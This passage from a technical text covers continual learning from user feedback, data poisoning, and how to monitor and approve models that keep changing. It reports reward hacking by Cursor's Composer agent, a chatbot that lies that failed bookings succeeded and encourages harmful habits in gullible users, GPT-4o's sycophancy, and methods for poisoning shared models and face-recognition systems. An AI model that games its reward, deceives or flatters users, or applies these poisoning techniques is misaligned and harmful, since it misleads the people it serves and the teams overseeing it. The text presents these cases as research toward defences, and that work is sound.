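Cursor Tab, the suggestion model in the Cursor code editor, is a large-scale example of the loop. Jackson and colleagues describe a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training on this reward therefore teaches the model to show nothing when a suggestion is unlikely to be accepted.

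The version that Cursor described in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both versions had the same number of chances to make a suggestion, the total number accepted rose by only about 1%. Most of the gain came from fewer rejections. For example, if the old acceptance rate was 25%, 1,000 suggestions with 750 rejections would become 790 with about 537.

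A programmer who accepts a suggestion might not have written the same code unprompted. A higher acceptance rate could therefore mean that the model predicts programmers better, or that programmers have started to follow the model.

In March 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it against a set of tests. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

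They also report two ways in which Composer learned to exploit the reward. The engineers had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since the reward didn't penalise code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the engineers noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward.

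Both exploits depended on an option with a reward of zero. In Cursor Tab, the designers wanted the model to choose that option when its confidence was low, but in Composer the option became a way for the model to avoid work. Designers of such a reward can check for this by listing every outcome that produces no score and asking what would happen if the model chose it much more often.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with than simulated training does, because real users are trying to get something done and will complain. This argument is convincing for broken tool calls, where the user sees that the task has failed, but much less convincing when the user can't see the failure or likes the result.

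### When ratings reward the wrong thing

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied such cases with simulated users. They repeatedly trained a chatbot with 8 billion parameters on how these users rated its replies. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

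In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit. Most rated honest advice highly, but 2% gave good ratings to encouragement. After training, the chatbot encouraged the habit in these users and behaved properly with the rest. It distinguished the two groups by cues about each user's character, even when it was not told outright that the 2% were gullible.

This kind of harm is hard to see in averages. If the chatbot behaves badly with all of the susceptible 2% and nobody else, 98% of conversations look fine, and a test on 100 randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of including no one affected. On standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as before training.

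Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety training data, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter detected less reliably.

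The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the rules for how they gave ratings. The result would apply to real users only if some of them reward harmful replies and the model can recognise those people. Both seem plausible for a service with millions of users.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this was a batch update that combined several separately tested changes, so the model was not learning continually from each conversation. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings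 probably contributed, but OpenAI did not isolate their effect.

Before the release, the model did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time and released the model because users in the trial liked it. A trial based on user ratings can't detect sycophancy, because sycophancy can raise those ratings.

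OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday. If a new version came out every five hours, two days of observation would span nine or ten versions, and the team would first have to work out which one had introduced the problem.

### Models that learn from users every day

Despite these problems, researchers are making a stronger case for learning from use. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a cycle in which wider use gives the model more experience to learn from, and that learning improves it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) found that models trained on people's follow-up messages in real conversations followed instructions better without losing other abilities. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) adds that a single message may justify several changes,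 each for a different kind of task, or none.

Gains from one round of training don't show what happens after many. Jackson and colleagues' method needs fresh data from the current version of the model for every update, so each version determines what the next one learns from. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small language models for up to a simulated year. Each day a model worked for simulated users, and each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful. The judge could be the true outcome, the model itself, or a separate model that read the user's reaction.

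In a simulated online shop, models that learned from true outcomes improved from 13 to 62 points out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own work reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. In a year-long run, models that judged their own work but also received input from the user ended at an average of 5 points, below their starting score.

Users' politeness did more damage than their complaints. When users thanked the assistant for trying and left without buying anything, one version of the separate judge scored the attempt as a success. Three of five models collapsed after one night of training on one to three such attempts. They learned not to complete purchases, so almost all the attempts they could learn from afterwards were failures.

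A stricter judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It misclassified 1.0% of polite failures as successes, down from 15.8%. For two weeks, four of five models did nearly as well as those trained on true outcomes. But the judge accepted only about two lessons a day, and by day 60 those four models had fallen to between 9 and 22 points, for reasons that are still unclear.

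No judge could make up for what users didn't know. In a customer-service task, customers couldn't see the database that the assistant was supposed to change, and they sincerely thanked it for work it had not done. As a result, 80% of the lessons came from failures. On airline tasks, the success rate of the larger of the two models fell from 25% to 2%, while the same model trained on true outcomes rose from 28% to 35%. Kongsilp's models were very small, and all the users were simulated. Larger models may judge reactions better, but they still can't recover information that the user never had.

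### What counts as harm

A recommender can change someone's preferences without harming them, as when it introduces them to jazz, or it can harm them by drawing them into compulsive viewing. A designer who judges by the person's original preferences will count both changes as failures, but one who judges by the resulting preferences will count a thorough enough manipulation as a success.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that no neutral option exists, because preferences form through interaction and any system that structures the interaction will influence them. Schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, and most people accept this. Kanwal and Tran would therefore allow influence but limit, among other things, how far a system may shift someone's preferences, how much conflict it creates between short-term wants and deeper values, and how much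 the person later regrets the result.

A stricter standard would accept a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, while almost any useful policy might fail it. The jazz recommendation fails if the listener would currently rather hear something else.

Their own standard also has a gap, because the check on regret relies on the person's final preferences, which the system may have shaped. The check works only together with the limit on how far preferences may shift, and somebody has to choose that limit. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalised models but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become the user's preferences.

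Designers of robots and cars can avoid much of this dispute by measuring physical effects. For example, they can check whether people step into traffic to let a robot pass, which is unsafe regardless of what those people have come to prefer.

### Testing the remedies

A penalty for induced change worked in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, but it lowered engagement by about 30% compared with the unpenalised long-run recommender. The recommender also has to predict how users' tastes would change under a policy it hasn't tried. Estimating this from past interactions gave the unpenalised recommender a combined score of 7.17, when its true score was 3.36. The penalised recommender still ranked well ahead, so the estimates were accurate enough for choosing between the two, but not for measuring the harm.

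A similar penalty can stabilise the delivery robot's feedback loop. Suppose each refit moves the estimate only halfway from an anchor of 1 metre to the new best fit. With k = 0.5, people then step aside 1.67 metres instead of 2. With k = 1.1, the estimate settles at 2.2 metres instead of growing without limit. The penalty reduces accuracy, though, since people in the second case actually step aside 3.4 metres. For this robot the error is on the safe side, because people leave more room than it predicts, but in other systems the same kind of error could be dangerous.

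A team can measure a system's influence on people more directly by holding out some users. It gives a randomly chosen group a fixed version of the system, or none, and compares them with everyone else. Kanwal and Tran cite a study of this kind from before the 2018 US election, in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being, but also followed the news less. The study couldn't settle whether the change was good overall.

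The outcome has to be something other than the signal used in training. OpenAI compared users of its new model with other users in a trial, but missed the problem partly because it relied on whether they liked the model. Effects on small groups are also hard to detect. If only 2% of users are affected, the effect on the average is 50 times smaller than if everyone were, and detecting it takes about 2,500 times as many users. The team should therefore make the comparison separately within vulnerable groups where it can identify them. On a street, held-out people also meet robots running the adaptive version, so a robotics team may have to hold out whole neighbourhoods.

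Delayed ratings give users time to discover what went wrong. A customer who thanks a chatbot for a booking will rate it differently after learning at the airport that the booking was wrong. OpenAI wrote in its first statement about GPT-4o, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Kongsilp suggests learning from later consequences, such as returned goods and cancelled bookings, which politeness doesn't distort. Cursor already measures whether edits remain in the code.

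Waiting makes feedback scarcer and older. If a team waits a week for ratings and releases a version every five hours, each rating applies to a model more than 30 versions old. Cursor's engineers warn that training on data from older versions makes a model more likely to over-optimise its reward.

Delayed ratings can also strengthen the incentive to change people. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender optimized for long-run engagement shifted users' tastes further than the one optimized for immediate engagement. Training a model on next month's ratings rewards anything that makes the user easier to please by then. It is therefore safer to use delayed ratings to check a model trained on another signal than to use them as the reward.

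## When someone feeds the model misleading data

People can also change a model on purpose. Someone who doesn't want delivery robots on their street could step in front of every robot that passes until the robots' shared model predicts that the pavement is always blocked. Security researchers call this data poisoning, which means feeding false or carefully chosen data to a system that learns.

A model that learns during use is easy to poison, because its training data come from whoever is present. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes such models as learning from incoming data without verifying them. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) cites experiments in which a few poisoned samples made the models' predictions substantially worse.

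### The attacker as a controller

The worst-case time to learn assumes that a person chooses every action the model observes, but only from actions to which the model assigns enough probability. A poisoning attacker usually controls only some of the data but doesn't have to behave like any plausible person. Otherwise the problem is the same, because both choose data to steer the update rule.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied a classifier that learns by gradient steps. The attacker knew the whole stream of data and could alter a limited number of examples. Attackers who considered the order of the data did more damage than those who ignored it. Models whose step size shrank quickly were the most vulnerable, probably because a few early examples determined most of what they learned. A designer who shrinks the step size to keep a model stable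 therefore has to protect the first data the model receives. Wang and Chaudhuri suggested using the average of many recent versions of the model but did not test this.

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned the attack into a full control problem. The attacker sees each observation before the model does and can replace it, but doesn't know what will come next. The state is the current model together with the incoming observation, and the attacker's input is the replacement. Each step has a cost:

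cost = λ × (distance of the model from the attacker's target) + (size of the alteration)

The attacker tries to minimise the total cost, with later steps counting slightly less. The higher λ is, the more the attacker prioritises the result over keeping the alterations small. Like the car at the crossing, the attacker plans several steps ahead, carries out the first one and then plans again.

In one simulated task, the attacker's total loss (lower is better for the attacker) was 3,643 with no alterations and 3,372 when the attacker minimised only the immediate loss. Planning ahead reduced it to 1,265, close to the 1,256 for an attacker who knew all the future data. The attacker who planned ahead made large alterations early and then needed only small ones to keep the model near the target. A security test that includes only step-by-step attacks could therefore badly underestimate the risk.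 However, this attacker knew the update rule and could alter every observation, which is more than most real attackers could do.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, computed an upper limit on the damage from any attacker who watches the model and adapts. Testing particular attacks can't give such a limit, because a stronger attack may exist. They assume that each data point has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker. They used the limit to choose how strongly to pull the model's weights towards zero, or how much random noise to add. In image classification tests with 1 to 5% poisoned data, none of the attacks they tried exceeded the limit. So far the method covers only linear classifiers and estimates of an average, so it can't give a limit for a neural network that keeps training.

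### The share an attacker needs

For a belief over two hypotheses, an engineer can work out by hand how much false data it takes to stop the model learning. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so each observation adds a number to the log odds. Suppose each honest observation adds 0.2 to the log odds of the truth, and each false one subtracts 2. If a share s of the observations is false, learning stalls when the two effects cancel:

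(1 − s) × 0.2 = s × 2, so s = 0.2 / (0.2 + 2) ≈ 9%

With a smaller share of false observations, the model still learns, but more slowly. If 5% are false, the average gain falls from 0.2 to 0.09, and going from 50% to 90% belief in the truth takes about 24 observations instead of 11. If 15% are false, belief shifts toward the false hypothesis and reaches 90% after about 17 observations.

A designer can raise the share of the data an attacker needs by capping the effect of any single observation. If no observation can change the log odds by more than 0.5, the attacker needs 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%.

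These figures are averages over a long stream, but an attacker can concentrate false data at one moment. Three false observations in a row cancel 30 honest ones without the cap, and seven or eight with it. If a car commits to a manoeuvre as soon as its belief passes a threshold, a deceptive road user only has to mislead it until then.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived a formula of the same form for a system that detects unusual web traffic. The system keeps an average of past data and accepts new data within a distance r of it. The accepted data then shift the average. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the data, the expected shift is at most

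ν / (1 − ν) × r

The attacker can shift the average by about 0.1 r with 9% of the data, about 0.4 r with 29%, and the full distance r with 50%. The formula assumes that the honest data stay centred on the same point and that the system always accepts them.

### What the cap costs

The cap also weakens accurate evidence when someone does something surprising. In the crossing example with β = 5, one clear movement of the wheel adds 5 to the log odds, normally enough to make the model almost certain. With the cap, one movement raises the belief from 50% to only 62%, and it takes five to pass 90%. At ten observations a second, the four extra observations delay the car's response by 0.4 seconds, during which it travels 3.2 metres at 8 metres per second. If the belief is already at 99% when the driver changes plans, it takes ten observations instead of one to bring it below 50%.

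The cap may also give less protection than the 29% figure suggests, because that figure assumes every honest observation adds 0.2. Suppose nine honest observations out of ten add nothing and the tenth adds 2, which gives the same average. The cap cuts the tenth to 0.5, so the average falls to 0.05. The attacker then needs only 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), which is 9% again, and the model learns from honest observations a quarter as fast. A designer should therefore apply the cap to recordings of real people before calculating the share an attacker needs.

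### Gradual takeover of a face-recognition system

Some face-recognition systems add each accepted image to their stored images of the user, so that they keep working as the user ages or grows a beard. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) simulated attackers who exploited these updates to make a system gradually accept their own faces. They tested 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, and counted an attack as successful if the system then accepted at least half of the attacker's ordinary photographs.

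Attackers who knew which recognition network the system used succeeded in over 70% of cases within ten attempts. Those who didn't know succeeded in about 15%. The system still recognised its rightful user almost as well as before, so the user would probably notice nothing wrong.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the system compared faces. A single added image was enough in roughly 40 to 60% of cases when the system compared a new face with the nearest stored image, but in only 1 to 4% when it used the average of all stored images. Giving more weight to recent images helps a system follow changes in the user's face, but it also made the attack faster. With the average-based method, it raised the success rate after three images from 9–20% to 55–86%.

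Lovisotto and colleagues also developed a defence that checks whether successive updates move the stored data in the same direction. An attacker has to keep moving the data towards one particular face, while ordinary changes are more scattered. The defence detected over 99% of attacks by the second image, when the system still accepted the attacker less than 6% of the time. These attackers were not trying to evade the check, and one who knew about it might do better.

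The check also flagged roughly 5 to 8% of legitimate updates. Error rates were highest for glasses, at 11 to 15%, because sunglasses in particular shift every image in a similar direction. For someone who unlocks a phone 50 times a day, a 7% rate would mean three or four false alarms. A reasonable response to an alarm is therefore to leave that image out of the update until the user enters a passcode, rather than lock the user out.

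### One user and a shared model

Attackers can also poison a model that many people share. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that one ordinary user, with only prompts and up or down votes, could change a language model for everyone. After training on a few hundred such interactions, a 7-billion-parameter model stated invented facts and became more likely to write insecure code. Its general abilities were hardly affected, so standard tests would not reveal the change.

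In the experiment on invented facts, the attacker supplied 10% of 2,000 training examples. One user of a service with millions of users would normally supply a far smaller share, but what matters is their share of the data on the particular subject. If hardly anyone else asks about that subject, the attacker may supply nearly all the data on it. Similarly, one person could supply most of what a delivery robot learns about a quiet street, even if they contribute very little of its data overall.

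### What each defence assumes

| Defence | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the influence of each observation | Enough honest data arrive to outweigh the false data | Slower response to honest surprises |
| Use a median or similar robust average | Many independent contributors, most of them honest | Unusual but honest people count for less |
| Learn only from trusted sources | The system can verify the source, and the source is reliable | Less data |
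| Quarantine data before learning from them | A check can reveal the harm in time | Delay |
| Keep a separate model for each user | The system knows who is supplying the data | Less data for each model |

Limits on individual observations give weak protection on their own. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, proved that a filter that only rejects examples above a certain size always lets an attacker move the model quickly towards a chosen target, because small steps in the same direction add up. Filters that compared new examples with a clean set of earlier data worked better. When 10% of the stream was poisoned, errors were mostly lowest with filters that kept 70 or 90% of the honest examples. Stricter filters removed too much honest data, and looser ones let the poisoning work quickly.

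An attacker can also do more damage when the task is harder. In one simple task, where every honest example contains all the information the model needs, an attacker who adds one example for every ten honest ones can cause errors on at most 10% of honest examples. In a harder task with 10,000 features, where each honest example gives information about only one feature, the same attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples.

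Robust averages work best when a system can compare many people. If nine people step aside by 1 metre and an attacker steps aside by 11, the mean is 2 metres but the median is still 1. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that uses medians to protect a neural network as it adapts. But if one person in ten uses a wheelchair and can't step aside, the median won't reflect that person either. An attacker can also control the median by using enough accounts to outnumber everyone else.

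A central server can look for outliers among all its contributors. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) points out that without such a server, each learner receives updates from only a few others and has to judge which to trust. A robot watching a single pedestrian cannot look for outliers this way because it has nobody to compare the pedestrian with.

Some systems can verify the source directly, for example by asking for a PIN before updating a user's stored face. For online feedback, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends recording each source's authority and how quickly it submits ratings, and looking for sudden shifts within one group or suspiciously regular timing. A robot can't verify a pedestrian with a PIN, so a robotics team may have to rely on data from its own staff and test sites.

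A robot has to react to a pedestrian in front of it before the team can check what it observed. It can use the observation to update a temporary belief about that pedestrian, and keep the observation out of the shared model until the team has checked it.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, developed an automatic check for models that train on one batch of data after another. A large change in the model could mean that the new batch is poisoned, or that an honest batch is correcting damage from earlier ones. Their check compares the last two changes in a way that removes the influence of all earlier batches, and rejects a batch that looks poisoned. They prove that the model still converges if the attacker poisons only a fixed number of batches, however badly, and honest ones keep arriving.

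Separate models would confine the voting attack to the attacker's own account. They don't help if an attacker can pose as someone else, which is how the attack on face recognition worked. *FedPoisonTTP* also warns that personalised models can be vulnerable in federated systems, where users' devices train a model together.

### Why slow poisoning looks like real change

Hu and Duan's guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who keeps poisoning a fixed fraction of the batches. They prove that if such an attacker can shift the data in a consistent direction, then in some cases no method that works by limiting each update can guarantee convergence. This holds even if each shift is small, because the poisoned batches are statistically indistinguishable from a real change in the data. If the attacker can add only limited noise with no consistent direction, convergence is still possible.

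Suppose pedestrians get used to a delivery robot and let it pass one centimetre closer each week, so that the usual distance falls from 100 to 70 centimetres over 30 weeks. A group that wanted the robot to pass dangerously close to people could produce the same data.

Slower learning only delays the attack. Kloft and Laskov calculated the delay for an attacker who controls all the new data. If the system's average always has the weight of 100 examples, the attacker can shift it by 3r with 300 examples. If the system starts with 100 examples and keeps every new one, the same shift takes at least 1,900. For a shift of 5r, the figures are 500 and about 14,700. A system that keeps every example would be similarly slow to follow a genuine change in the data.

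As in the crossing example, telling real change from false data takes outside evidence. The delivery robot's team could ask pedestrians whether the distance feels comfortable, or compare several neighbourhoods. If people are getting used to robots, they should be moving closer in most neighbourhoods, while a small group of attackers can only be in a few. A change in one neighbourhood could still be real, for example because a school has opened there, so someone would have to investigate.

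The team also has to decide how much the model can change without such evidence. It could let the robot reduce its passing distance from 100 to 90 centimetres on its own and require confirmation for anything closer. A patient attacker could then reduce the distance by at most 10 centimetres. Where people really are comfortable with 70 centimetres, the robot will keep more distance than it needs to until someone confirms the change. Increases in distance need a limit too, because an attacker could otherwise teach the robot to keep so far from people that it can no longer use the pavement.

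## Monitoring, rolling back and approving a model that changes

A model may get worse even when the team limits how much it changes and filters the data it learns from. The team then has to notice the problem, find the update that caused it and return to a version that worked. These steps all depend on what the team sets up before the first update.

### From the log to the release

The preparations start with a log, which should record for each observation the input, the prediction the model made before learning from that observation, the outcome and the model version. If the model is a belief over a few goals, the system can also save every update. A network with a million weights takes up about 4 megabytes, so saving it ten times a second would fill about 144 gigabytes an hour. The team can instead save it once an hour and recompute the updates in between from the log. To do so, the team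 also needs the update rule, its settings and any random numbers used in training.

The team also keeps a complete copy of the tested model as an anchor and runs it alongside the adapting model on the same inputs. The system doesn't act on the anchor's predictions, but it scores them in the same way, and comparing the two models' error rates helps to locate a problem.

| Anchor's errors | Adapting model's errors | Likely cause |
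|---|---|---|
| Steady | Rising | The updates are making the model worse |
| Rising | Steady | People or places have changed and the model is following |
| Rising | Rising | Something the updates can't correct, such as a faulty camera |

Rising errors in the anchor alone still need investigating, because a patient attacker could produce the same pattern.

Without an anchor, the team might miss such a change. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) added a lasting change to data such as traffic and weather records. A frozen model forecast the data, and a small adapter corrected the forecasts. Within 960 time steps, a detector that monitored the frozen model's errors raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs, while one that monitored the errors after correction raised none, because the adapter had compensated for the change.

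Running the adapter and the frozen model side by side can also show that adaptation isn't worth having. The adapter beat the frozen model in 12 of 15 comparisons when it received every outcome immediately, but lost in 29 of 30 with two kinds of feedback that were more realistic. A team should therefore test with the same delay in outcomes that the system will have in use.

A new version starts as a candidate that runs beside the current one without controlling anything. Suppose the current version alone misses in 3% of cases, the candidate alone misses in 2%, and the two do equally well in the rest. With the kind of sequential test described below, the team needs about 4,600 independent cases to conclude, at a 1% risk of error, that the candidate is better. But this comparison can't show how people will react to a robot that acts on the candidate's predictions, so the first release should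 go to only a few robots.

Before that release, the candidate should pass tests on fixed cases, such as recordings of children running into the road, to show whether it has lost an ability the model used to have. It should also pass tests on recent cases, which show whether it works for the people it is now used with. If developers keep adjusting candidates until they pass the fixed cases, a pass gradually becomes weaker evidence, so some of the test data should be new each time.

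### A test that the team can read at any time

After the release, the team watches for a rise in errors. Suppose a model's predicted regions should miss 5% of the time, and the team tests each day's new data for a higher miss rate. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 days is 63%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that repeating an ordinary test on a growing dataset also raises the false-alarm rate.

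Sequential tests allow for repeated checking. One kind works like a bet against the model. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the miss rate has risen to 15%. Each miss multiplies the stake by 0.15/0.05 = 3, and each hit multiplies it by 0.85/0.95 ≈ 0.895. If the true miss rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1

so the stake neither grows nor shrinks on average. Statisticians call such a stake a test martingale. A result known as Ville's inequality limits how often it can become large by chance:

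probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

To see why, suppose 10,000 monitors watch sound models, and each stops betting when its stake reaches 100. The expected stake is still 1 per monitor, so the expected total is 10,000, and on average at most 100 monitors can reach 100. A team that raises an alarm only at 100 can therefore check the stake after every observation and still have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

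The delay before a true alarm depends on how fast the stake grows. If the miss rate has risen to 15%, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by

0.15 × ln 3 + 0.85 × ln 0.895 ≈ 0.070

per observation. Reaching ln 100, or 4.6, takes about 66 observations. The true average is slightly higher, because the final miss usually carries the stake past 100.

Larger rises are much quicker to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows this for increases in loss in general. The table gives the approximate detection delay when the bet matches the size of the rise.

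| Miss rate rises from 5% to | Observations before the alarm | Time at ten a second |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1,220 | 2 minutes |
| 10% | 223 | 22 seconds |
| 15% | 66 | 6.6 seconds |
| 30% | 14 | 1.4 seconds |

A monitor that bets on a miss rate of 15% tends to lose its stake if the rate rises only to 8%, and will probably never detect the rise. The team can instead split the stake among bets on several rates. Putting only half of it on 15% delays detection of a rise to 15% by about ten observations.

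### Changes that come late

The stake shrinks while the model's miss rate is correct. After 1,000 such observations, the stake is typically about 10⁻²², and detecting a rise to 15% would then take about 790 observations instead of 66.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's own test has a similar weakness. It works for any bounded measure of loss and raises an alarm when

lower bound on the current average loss > upper bound on the loss in testing + tolerance

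The tolerance prevents alarms about harmless changes. In an experiment with distorted images of handwritten digits, shifting the digits was the only distortion that consistently raised a network's error beyond the tolerance, although it was arguably the mildest to a human eye. For data that keep changing, the test uses the average loss since monitoring began. If a model is wrong 5% of the time for the first 10,000 observations and 15% of the time from then on, that average passes 10% only after another 10,000 observations.

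Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one remedy, which is to start a new test at every observation and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. This guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms, instead of limiting the chance of ever raising one. With a threshold of 100, that minimum is only 100 observations. A robot that scores one prediction a second scores 28,800 in an eight-hour working day. To guarantee an average of at least one working day between false alarms, its threshold has to be 28,800, and detecting a rise to 15% then takes about 146 observations.

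In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of monitoring to models that change during use. They compare the average loss of all the adapted versions so far with the original version's loss in testing. When the true outcomes are unknown, their method can use the model's uncertainty as a stand-in for its errors. After each update, it recalibrates that stand-in on 1,000 labelled examples from before deployment.

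On heavily distorted images, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It also detected a model that had collapsed and was putting every image in the same category. But when only the network's last layer adapted, the monitor failed on severe changes until the researchers replaced uncertainty with a different stand-in. They allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm and acknowledged that the delays may be too long where late detection is harmful. A robot that predicts people's movements can usually see what they did a moment later, so it can use the version of the monitor that relies on true outcomes, which needs fewer assumptions.

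### When errors come in clusters

The 1% limit on false alarms holds only if the chance of a miss is at most 5% at every step, whatever happened earlier. Predictions about people often break this condition. Suppose a robot predicts a pedestrian's position one second ahead, ten times a second, and the pedestrian turns unexpectedly. The ten or so predictions made in the second before the turn may then all miss. Five misses in a row are enough to raise the stake from 1 to 243, so a single unexpected turn can set off the alarm.

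Han and colleagues measured how overlap between forecasts affects false alarms. In their simulation, a forecaster predicted the next 96 values at every step, so consecutive forecasts had 95 values in common. Nothing harmful happened in any of the 60 runs, so any alarm was false. The monitor raised an alarm in two or three runs when each forecast was scored on fresh data, and in 58 or 59 when the data overlapped. Scoring only forecasts that didn't overlap restored the guarantee for a fixed model, but for a model that was learning it only reduced the false alarms.

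The robot in the example should therefore score one prediction a second instead of ten, so the 66 observations take 66 seconds. That spacing may still be too short, because one person's habits can link errors that are several seconds apart. In Han and colleagues' real data, the frozen models' errors also set off the monitor in all 45 runs. A team should measure how often the alarm sounds on ordinary recordings before relying on the calculated rate.

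### What the monitor is too slow to catch

If each observation has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the probability the car assigns to a left turn can rise from 1% to 90% in 17 observations. A monitor that requires 66 observations to raise an alarm still needs 49 more. At ten observations a second, those take 4.9 seconds, during which a car moving at 8 metres per second travels 39 metres, so the encounter will usually be over before the alarm.

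The limits on the update therefore have to keep the system safe until the monitor can react. Suppose a team has tested a weight up to 0.3 from its anchor, and the monitor needs 66 seconds to react. With only a speed limit, the weight could change by at most 0.0045 a second, which is too slow to learn much about anyone during an encounter. A limit on distance from the anchor works better here. For a belief, the planner has to keep enough room to stop if the belief is wrong.

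Monitoring works better for a model that many robots share. If 50 robots each score one prediction a second, and they meet different people, the monitor collects 66 observations in 1.3 seconds. But pooling the data would hide a fault confined to one robot or street, so the team also needs to monitor each robot and street separately.

### Small losses that add up

The choice of comparison matters just as much when a team approves updates. Suppose the team accepts any update that is at most one point worse than the previous version, because smaller differences are hard to measure. Ten updates can then lose ten points in total, even though each passed. If each update must instead be at most one point worse than the anchor, the total loss can't exceed one point, apart from errors in the tests.

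Medical researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can occur in drug trials when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the latest accepted one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill people the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update could lose up to five points on one measure if it improved the other.

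In one simulation, every proposed version was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table shows the final sensitivity and specificity, since the two were almost equal.

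| Approval rule | Steady decline | Decline and improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Comparing each new version only with the first prevented a large fall below the starting point, but once the software had improved, a much worse version could still pass. Comparing with every approved version did well in both simulations, though it slowed improvement somewhat. When the developer proposed large improvements every time, average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.75, compared with 0.79 for approving everything.

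These results depend on a stable population. When the simulated conditions kept changing which version was better, the strict rule ended at 0.63, while the first version scored 0.77. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such earlier controls limit errors only when the data come from one unchanging source. People's behaviour changes, so a robotics team should score the old and new versions on the same recent data rather than rely on the old version's original score.

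### Keeping the old model in the mix

A system can blend the predictions of an old and a new version of a model, learning how much weight to give each, instead of choosing between them. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues developed this method for software that estimates patients' risk of disease (*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, 2021). The system keeps one model frozen, refits another as new data arrive, and uses Bayes' rule to update their weights after each outcome.

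The method limits how much worse the blend's average loss can be than the frozen model's, even if the data change in the most harmful way. For its simpler version, the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to

(d / T) × ln(1 + T / d)

where d is the number of adjustable values in the blend and T is the number of patients. With three values, going from 500 patients to 10,000 makes the limit about 13 times smaller. With hundreds of values, it may be too loose to be useful.

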